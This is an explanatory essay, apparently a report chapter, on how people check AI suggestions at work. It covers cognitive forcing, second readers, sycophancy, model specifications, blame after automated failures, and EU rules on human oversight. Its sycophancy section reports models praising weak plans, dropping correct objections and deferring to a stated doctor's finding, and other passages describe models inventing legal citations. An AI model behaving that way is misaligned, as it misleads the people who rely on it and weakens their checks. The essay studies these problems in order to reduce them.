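Some disagreement among AI advisers seems to protect people from relying on them too much. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. A small panel improved accuracy over a single AI, but a larger one brought no further gain. People relied too much on the panel when it was nearly unanimous, and one dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement only confused them. The participants were individuals, but a team could reasonably expect a colleague who has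 reached a different answer to reduce that pressure too.

Both claims can therefore be true of the same team. Its members can catch a model's error if at least one of them has separate knowledge and the others listen. The hiring groups without a model usually failed to combine what they knew, even though they held all the facts between them, and the juniors in Lee and colleagues' study usually lost the argument. None of these experiments compared how many errors got through in groups using one model and in groups using several. Until one does, the number of people who approved a suggestion is a poor measure of how well the group checked it. It is more useful to ask what each person looked at besides the suggestion.

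## How should suggestions be offered so that people still judge for themselves?

People are more likely to consider more than a suggestion if the way it is presented gives them a reason to. An organisation can change the procedure, for instance by having staff answer a question before they see the model's answer. A developer can change what the model's suggestions contain and how readily they agree with the user. The evidence on procedures is much better than the evidence on the model's behaviour. It suggests that it is fairly easy to get people to accept fewer suggestions but hard to get them to reject only the wrong ones.

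### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept a suggestion, for instance by having them answer first, wait for the advice, or work out the model's answer from hints. Much of the research on using it with AI goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which found that people relied less on wrong recommendations under cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown an explanation for each recommendation. One likely reason is that the software enforces the extra step, whereas people can skim an explanation.

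People tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction might therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

Cognitive forcing also helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. They are probably also the most likely to question a suggestion without prompting, so the method may be least helpful to people who tend to accept suggestions without question.

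### Who should answer first?

The simplest kind of cognitive forcing has people answer before they see the model's answer. In the experiments that compared this with showing the model's answer first, it didn't make people more accurate, either among the physicians who used a language model in Everett and colleagues' study or among groups solving logic puzzles.

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four studies of medical diagnosis. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee scans, 44 medical professionals reading ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judging endoscopy videos.

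| Right answers | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the AI's answer from the start | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Person answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person settles disagreements with the AI | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In the two studies that tested both orders, people did better when they saw the AI's answer from the start than when they answered first, by 7 points for knee scans and 16 for ECGs. In both studies, the AI was more accurate than unaided people. People who have already committed to an answer may keep it despite good advice, as many kidney specialists did when GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. In three of the four studies, people who answered first ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

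The size of the gaps is less certain. In the ECG study, people who saw the AI's answer from the start never gave an unaided one, so we can't tell whether they were already better at reading ECGs than the other group. In the knee study, the radiologists used one order for half of the scans and the other order for the rest, and one half may have been easier.

The results may not carry over to language models either. The AI in the knee and ECG studies was simulated, and the researchers describe none of the four systems as a language model. A language model can supply an argument, which gives a person more to examine than a verdict such as "abnormal".

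There are still good reasons for a person to answer first. It gives them practice at the task, which they need to keep checking the model's work. In creative work, it also helps keep different people's work from becoming alike, because each person starts from their own idea. Cabitza and colleagues judge that people are less at risk of becoming dependent on the AI when they answer first, but they did not measure this. An organisation that mainly wants right answers might let a clearly stronger AI go first, while one that needs staff who can still work without the AI might have them answer first and accept a small loss of accuracy.

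### A second reader instead of advice

In three of the four studies, the best result came from a procedure in which nobody saw the AI's answer. One person judges the case, and software compares that judgement with the AI's. The person's answer stands if the two agree; otherwise a second person judges the case afresh, and that answer is final. Cabitza and colleagues only simulated this procedure, by drawing at random from answers that participants had already given.

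A little arithmetic shows when it works. Suppose people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if they differ and the second person is right:

*h* × *a* + *h* × [*h* × (1 − *a*) + *a* × (1 − *h*)]

For the knee scans, *h* is 0.76 and *a* is 0.80, which gives 0.87, the same as the simulation. For the ECGs, *h* is only 0.54, so the second person settles disagreements little better than a coin toss. The formula gives 0.64, which is below the AI's 0.70. For endoscopy, the formula gives about 0.88, but the simulation reached only 0.85, perhaps because people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong.

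The second-reader method takes less work than it might seem. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 68% of knee scans, so 100 scans would need 132 human judgements. Cabitza and colleagues count 200 when each person answers both before and after seeing the AI's answer. This comparison overstates the saving a little, because reconsidering a case usually takes less time than judging a new one. Still, the second-reader method requires a second full judgement only when the radiologist and the AI disagree.

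Its main weakness is that it leaves out the AI's reasons. It works better for verdicts, which either match or don't, than for drafts and plans, where the useful part may be a detail nobody had thought of. The simulation also can't show whether the first reader would become less careful if they knew a second one was available.

Cabitza and colleagues also offer a chart for choosing an arrangement based on people's accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how well people tell good advice from bad. The chart correctly identified the most accurate arrangement in all four studies. However, one of its formulas assumes that people who see the AI's answer from the start never do worse than the AI alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI often did worse than the AI alone, so an organisation should test an arrangement on its own cases before relying on the chart.

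### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

Other methods change how the advice looks but keep the order the same. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three of them on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers gave right and wrong advice equally often.

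One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw an argument that never stated its answer, or a calculation without its last step.

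The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their own first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Didn't follow right advice (underreliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer each clearly reduced overreliance. Underreliance seems to have risen in both groups, though the increases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice (p = 0.04).

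Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a person disagrees with a model 100 times, and the model is right in 90 of those cases. At the rates in the table, highlighting would stop the person from following about two wrong suggestions and about 13 right ones. If the model were right only half the time, as in the experiment, highlighting would stop the person from following nine wrong suggestions and seven right ones.

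The results with the bean jars were less encouraging, because no method improved the balance. When people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the share who ignored helpful advice entirely rose from 9% to 33%, apparently because many decided the advice wasn't worth the effort. People who had to finish the calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, as people given plain advice.

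The disclaimer's success is encouraging because disclaimers are easy to add, but the evidence is weak. It comes from two logic questions, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. Everyone in the experiment had already answered alone, which is itself a kind of cognitive forcing, so a disclaimer might do less for someone who goes straight to the model.

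Highlighting worked much better in Spatharioti and colleagues' search tool, where the figures marked in red were usually wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the colours marked words that the model might easily have replaced with others, which can happen even when the facts are right. People who saw these highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights also gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

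### Recommending a plan or commenting on one

All these methods start from a finished answer, which the person has to judge by reasoning backwards from it. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop where many researchers instead favoured using the model to help people reason forwards, from the problem to a solution of their own.

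*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on an investment task. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 funds. They first chose funds without AI, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants built on GPT-4o. One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. The other required people to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted comments about risks and gaps into that text. It was instructed not to recommend particular funds.

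| | Recommendations | Comments on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the revision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Found that the AI gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed | 43% | 67% |

People took twice as long when they had to write a plan, and they spent about half of that time writing. They also looked at more funds, which suggests that they did more of the thinking themselves. About 45% of their trades with the first assistant followed its recommendations, while 23% of their trades with the second assistant departed from the plan they had written. These two figures measure different things, and some people would have made a recommended trade anyway.

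It isn't clear which assistant led to better portfolios. People added slightly more countries to their portfolios after using the assistant that commented on their plans, but the one that made recommendations did slightly more to balance portfolios across industries. Results varied widely from person to person, and the researchers ran no significance tests on such a small group. The researchers also made up the future share prices, so people's satisfaction with the outcome is weak evidence that they decided well.

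Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. This seems reasonable because the two serve different needs. A recommendation can introduce an option the person would never have considered, such as the extra day for Marta's crates. Comments are more useful to someone who already has a plan and wants to find its weak points. According to research that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, step-by-step help suits people who are new to a task, want to learn, or face a complex decision. Someone doing a routine task may be better off with the finished answer.

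### A model that leads and asks for input

A writer who asks a model for a complete draft has a similar problem, since there is little left to do except review it. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 system that takes the lead but keeps asking the writer to contribute. It follows the stages that experienced co-authors use, from setting a goal and brainstorming to outlining, drafting and revising. At each stage it offers choices or asks a question, and it adds text in small pieces. A separate reviewing program reads the draft without access to the conversation, so earlier decisions don't influence its criticism.

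Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts based on research papers, one with CoWriter and one with an ordinary chat window and shared document. Both systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The students responded to 235 of CoWriter's questions and proposals and 109 of the ordinary system's. CoWriter made more, and the students also responded to a larger share (57% versus 47%).

Eleven students were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one preferred the other post. Despite the extra involvement, sessions with CoWriter took no longer, averaging 62 minutes compared with 68 without it. Most students also found CoWriter less demanding. In the cognitive forcing experiments, by contrast, the methods that helped people perform better tended to be less popular. Perhaps people would rather be asked for their ideas than have an answer withheld.

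The study didn't measure whether the students judged the model's contributions any better, and a writer can answer many questions and still let a false claim through. CoWriter's citations should make checking easier, because they pointed to passages of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), while the ordinary system's pointed to nearly 13,000 tokens on average. The two systems also differed in so many ways that the study can't show which feature helped. A language model counted the questions and responses, and its agreement with two human annotators on a sample was only moderate.

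### What a useful suggestion contains

A good colleague who drew up Marta's schedule would also have told her that nobody had confirmed the climate control for Tuesday, and that the extra day for the crates was common practice but hadn't come up at the meeting. Marta would have known from these remarks what was in doubt and where to look. A model could include the same kind of remarks with its suggestions. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not have helped her find the clash.

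Marking suggestions as uncertain is useful only if the marked ones are wrong more often than the others. The agents' confidence ratings were little help to the quiz players, so a number such as "90% sure" may not help much. It is usually safer to state which fact is missing, because the person can then look for it.

Giving reasons for a suggestion helps when people can check them against an outside source. A link to the clause in the lender's contract lets Marta see whether the contract requires 72 hours. She also has to consider whether the clause applies to her wall, because a citation can seem to support a wrong answer. This sometimes led the physicians who answered questions about skin disease to give up a right one.

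Offering a second option and stating its main drawback gives people something to compare. Several pairs in the software design study settled on the first design that appealed to them, and a model that offers only one plan makes it easy to do the same. But ten options would take time to read and might make the good one hard to find, so two or three are probably enough for most decisions.

A useful collaborator also disagrees when the evidence warrants disagreement and stays silent when it has nothing to add. A chat window replies to every message, but designers can build systems that don't. The system that advised ICLR's reviewers sent nothing when a review needed no changes, and the model that helped groups choose a job candidate wrote only when its message scored high enough for usefulness. Alibaba's best support agents might have done better with an assistant that appeared less often.

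### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model praises a weak plan, drops a correct objection when the user pushes back, or adjusts its answer to fit the user's opinion. This undermines any procedure that relies on the model as an independent check.

Tankelevitch and colleagues report an argument for why AI suggestions might weaken people's thinking. The philosopher John Dewey held that reflection begins with doubt, and that a person has to put off judgement while looking into the question. Polished text that agrees with the user can remove that doubt before the user has looked into anything. The theory is plausible, but Tankelevitch and colleagues still call for experiments to find out which features of a model's output affect critical thinking.

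In a 2026 test by Chappidi and colleagues, GPT-4o missed more blood clots when the prompt stated that a doctor had found none. This is the harm one would expect from sycophancy, but the model may instead have treated the doctor's finding as evidence.

The quiz players often kept a wrong answer when one of their agents gave the same one. This agreement was accidental, but people who treat it as confirmation would probably treat flattery the same way.

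Neither study followed sycophancy all the way from a user's opinion to a worse decision, so how much harm it does at work remains uncertain. The precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort. Users can leave their own opinion out of the request and ask for the strongest case against a plan without revealing who wrote it, which is more informative than asking "Is my plan good?"

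### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a February 2025 version, OpenAI wanted them to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Two of the new version's five values, honesty and supporting human agency, bear directly on suggestions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,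 choose and act for themselves.

If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would later decide as a decision already made. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads this as a rule to warn people and then let them make their own mistakes. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when a user compares job offers, the model may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

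To avoid sycophancy, a model should still give both sides of a Supreme Court decision to a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat, unless the user explicitly asks for a partisan view. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives OpenAI's reason, which is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation.

thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. Review at work supplies plenty of hard cases. Marta asked for a finished schedule, and a model that is faithful to her request will give her one, although a model that asked about the technician's calendar first would have served her better. The Spec's values support either response, and she might find the question annoying on a busy day.

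Anthropic has a comparable document, called a constitution, for its model Claude. thezvi describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and says Claude's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A user can't tell from this difference which model will object more reliably to a bad plan.

These documents state aims, and CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully live up to the new Spec. Measured behaviour can also differ between products that use the same model. CoWriter and the ordinary system ran on one model, but CoWriter's messages contained more than twice as many questions and proposals per 100 words because its designers had instructed it to involve the writer. An organisation can therefore influence how a model behaves by giving it instructions. It should also test the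 result, for example by submitting the same flawed plan twice, once with praise and once without, and comparing the objections.

### One reviewed decision, step by step

Suppose Marta has to choose the delivery date for the eleven paintings. The procedure below combines several of the methods above. Nobody has tested the combination, and the times are invented.

| Step | Reason | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
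| Marta writes down a date and her reasons before she asks the model | She stays in practice and has an answer to compare | 5 |
| She gives the model her notes and the contract, but not her date. She asks for a date, one alternative, the source of each claim and a list of missing facts | A model that has her answer may repeat it | 3 |
| She looks up the points where the answers differ in the contract or a colleague's calendar | If she asks the model again, it may defend the same error | 6 |
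| She checks one important fact that was in neither her notes nor the model's answer | If the two dates agree, they may rest on the same gap | 4 |
| If she still has doubts, the registrar picks a date from the original documents without seeing either answer | A fresh judgement is worth more than a second look at the same suggestion | 10, in about three cases out of ten |
| She records the date and what she checked, and later adds whether it worked | She learns when the model is reliable | 2 |

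The procedure takes 20 minutes, or 23 on average with the registrar's time. Asking for a date, skimming the answer and sending it might take five. The extra 18 minutes would be too much for a routine reminder. But if a wrong delivery date means five hours of rearranging for the team, preventing one such mistake in about every 17 decisions would make up for the extra time.

Marta answers first here, even though people in the experiments were not clearly more accurate when they did. She knows the building and will have to check many more schedules, so the practice is worth five minutes to her. A new colleague who knows little about deliveries might do better to read the model's answer first and spend the time checking its sources.

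With the original schedule, the two dates would have matched and the registrar would not have been involved. Only the fourth step could have caught the clash, and only if Marta used it to phone the technician. If she has time for only one check, she should make that call.

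## Who answers for the outcome when a suggestion is wrong?

Suppose Marta skips the call to the technician. The paintings arrive on Tuesday with the climate control off, the lender complains, and the museum's director asks who is responsible. The director might mean who caused the error, who could have prevented it, or who should answer for it now, and these can be different people.

The error came from Marta's incomplete notes and from a model that gave a confident date despite the gaps. Marta could have prevented it with a phone call, the technician by sharing the calendar, and the registrar by checking the dates. The lender will hold the museum responsible, and the director will probably hold Marta responsible because she sent the schedule.

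Workers worry both that they will get too much of the blame and that nobody will get any. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes workshops about AI agents that stand in for managers. One worker expected that if an agent's advice backfired, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." Another worried that agents would give people "something to blame".

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had only limited control. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

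One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the accident began with the repair of a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

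In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the nose was dangerously high and started again whenever they brought it down, which misled them. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had not yet replaced the sensors on that plane.

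Elish argues that designers, managers and regulators also shaped what happened but received less of the blame than the operators, whose mistakes she doesn't deny.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A technician could trigger the fault by typing commands too quickly, but the screen then showed that the machine had delivered no dose. The press learned of the accidents only after months of investigation, by which time the manufacturer had already been blamed. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly just after a highly publicised accident.

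Elish chose these accidents to explain an idea, so they can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. They also differ from most work with language models, because the pilots had only minutes to act, while someone reviewing a draft can usually wait a few hours. Reviewers are in a position closer to that of Elish's operators when they have too many drafts to read or can't open the file that contains the facts they need.

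### Rules that require a person to check

Many policies are meant to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies for government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. By relying on that checking anyway, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

Suppose a city wants software that flags suspicious benefit claims. Critics object that it makes too many mistakes, and the city replies that an official will review every flag. That settles the argument, and the city starts using the software. The official receives 200 flags a day and approves nearly all of them. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the city says the official made the decision.

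The official's workload is realistic. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after public review and democratic approval. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system instead of those who operate it. It would also slow the adoption of useful systems, and the necessary evidence often doesn't exist yet.

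His claim about what people can't do is too broad for some tasks. The emissions study showed that whether oversight works depends on the errors people have to find. That makes his demand for evidence more convincing, since an agency can't know in advance whether oversight will work.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. Unlike a model, a named official can reopen a benefit claim and can lose their job for handling one badly. The official can also listen to the family, ask for documents and change the decision. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

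This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person will prevent many errors. An official who misses mistakes among 200 flags may still be good at correcting one, because the family has said where to look. The appeal could also go to someone other than the person who clicked "approve", such as the manager who decided to use the software and can change it if complaints keep coming.

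### Professionals who didn't check

US courts have punished many lawyers for filing documents that cite cases a language model invented. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". It cited a database that had by then identified 239 such instances involving US lawyers.

A lawyer filed a brief containing 21 errors in the 5th Circuit. According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026), the judges fined her after finding her replies to their questions "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". She was therefore held responsible for her explanation as well as for the brief.

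Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* that a New York state appeals court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't verified the model's research. The court noted that the committee handling complaints against lawyers could also review the matter.

These lawyers could have looked up each case to see whether it existed, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how a language model works, so they were not moral crumple zones. A lawyer who doesn't have time to check every case can cite fewer.

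Courts sometimes penalize more than just the person who wrote the document. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented the law 14 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania penalized two lawyers for their roles in submitting at least eight false citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

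Some judges also criticise lawyers who fail to notice invented cases in an opponent's filings. The ABA Journal quotes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked the other side's citations. That lawyer had no part in the error but could have caught it before it reached the judge.

Outside the courts, a client may demand its money back. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic papers. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work. It is reasonable for a firm to pay when it sells a report under its own name and decides how its staff will check it.

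It isn't clear that these penalties make professionals more careful. The UIC Law Library counted more than 225 federal cases in the first three months of 2026, despite years of publicity. But more lawyers were probably using AI by then, so the number could have risen even if each had become more careful.

### When the model has a job title

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. This could change who feels responsible for checking its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts.

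Of these managers, 857 then took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. The researchers randomly varied only the stated drafter, which was an AI tool that the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

The "AI employee" label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes across the whole group, but it seemed to matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. The last column of the table combines the results for the tool with the estimated effects of the label.

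| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the planted errors found | 37% | about 30% |
| Accuracy score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for an extra review when it could cost them | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

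The F1 score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's corrections that were justified. It fell from 0.44 to 0.37, which is the 16% decline that summaries of the study usually mention. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, calls this a fall in "monitoring intensity", but the score measures how well managers caught errors rather than how hard they looked.

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label creates a gap between who seems responsible for a mistake and who can answer for it. A manager they interviewed said of an AI's error, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But the organisation can't discipline the technology, so a person still has to deal with the consequences.

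This result warrants caution. If 23% of the people in the experiment had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 60 people for each label. The shift in responsibility is also less statistically certain than the changes in accuracy and requests for review. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the outcomes but doesn't mention this subgroup. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had planned the comparison.

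The descriptions differed in time on the team as well as job title. Managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might have made ALEX-3 seem more reliable. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers didn't become worse at checking Alex's work, so time on the team probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

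Later accounts were less precise. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

The results on extra reviews are useful whether or not the label has an effect. Among managers who had read about a tool and had no AI agents on their organization charts, 98% asked for another reviewer when it was free, and 45% did when it could cost them. In the costly version, managers who asked received a payment if they had found fewer than half of the errors and a penalty if they had found most of them. On average they had found only about four in ten, so many who declined would have done better to ask.

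Wiles and colleagues worry that managers with an "AI employee" used extra review as a substitute for checking. That may be true, but these managers' requests for review also matched their need for help more closely than the requests of similar managers with a "tool" did. They had missed more errors, so it made sense for them to ask more often. An organisation that makes extra review free may find that nearly everything gets a second reviewer, who can then assume the first one was careful.

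### What European law asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including ones used in recruitment, education, credit and policing. Its *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

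Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the provider controls only some of its causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does too little about how systems are designed and the context in which people use them. A provider can warn a recruiter about automation bias, but her employer decides how many applications she reviews each day.

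The employer has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system of this kind to make or help make decisions about them, which gives them a chance to object. The article doesn't mention time, although a court might decide that the necessary support includes enough time.

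Compliance with human oversight requirements will be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective, or when an overseer is aware enough of automation bias. A company could give all its staff an hour of training and document it without catching any more errors.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028, when the main rules are expected to be in force, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment's text, from the Council of the EU, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards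 that providers need. The high-risk rules would probably never cover Marta's schedule, but the qualities they require of an overseer are also relevant to ordinary work.

### When is it fair to hold the reviewer responsible?

It is unfair to blame people for an error they couldn't have prevented. To prevent one, a reviewer needs the time, information and competence to notice it, and the authority to refuse the suggestion.

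None of these makes up for the lack of another. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, and more time with the same misleading reading might not have helped them. According to Elish, the Air France pilots had enough information to recover but little practice at it, because they had spent years monitoring automated planes. Participants in the emissions study had the information but often lacked the competence to use it.

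People may have the authority to reject an AI's suggestion but find it hard to use. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that when AI systems assigned work or resources, workers found that following the system was the default and departing from it was difficult. Managers often had good reason to discourage exceptions, because one person's change could disrupt everyone else's work. But reviewers will soon learn to approve suggestions if they must justify every refusal and never have to justify an approval.

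A lack of time or information doesn't always excuse the reviewer. A lawyer with a tight deadline can leave out a citation or ask the court for more time, and has a professional duty not to file anything unchecked. The excuse is much stronger for an employee who told a manager about the problem and was ordered to carry on.

The table applies the four conditions to Marta, first in her work on the original schedule and then in an invented job where she approves schedules that a model makes for several museums.

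| Condition | Her own schedule | The new job |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No fixed limit, and a call takes a few minutes | 40 schedules in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each |
| Information | The technician can tell her about the servicing | She can't see the other museums' calendars or contact their staff |
| Competence | She knows the building and how deliveries work | She has never visited most of the buildings |
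| Authority to refuse | She can change any date | Every change needs the director's written approval |

It is fair for Marta to answer for the original schedule. Her notes were incomplete, but she could easily have found the missing fact, and nobody had told her to accept the model's date. The registrar, who assumed that someone else had checked, bears a smaller share of the responsibility. The developer could have designed the model to point out that the notes didn't cover the climate control, but couldn't have known about the servicing.

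In the new job, most of the responsibility belongs to the director, who set the quota, withheld the information and made it hard to refuse. Marta should still report that she can't check the schedules properly. If she does and the director changes nothing, her signature on a schedule is evidence that she processed it, but not that she could have found its errors.

To decide such a case fairly, the museum needs to know what Marta could see and do at the time. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) suggests that AI agents should make their reasoning traceable, so that an organisation can divide responsibility among human and AI participants according to what each actually controlled and contributed. Tracing an error to the AI can help the museum fix it, but the museum still has to compensate the lender because the AI can't.

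In both versions, somebody should still take the lender's call and have the power to find out what happened and put it right. That person might be Marta or the director, and doesn't have to be the one at fault.
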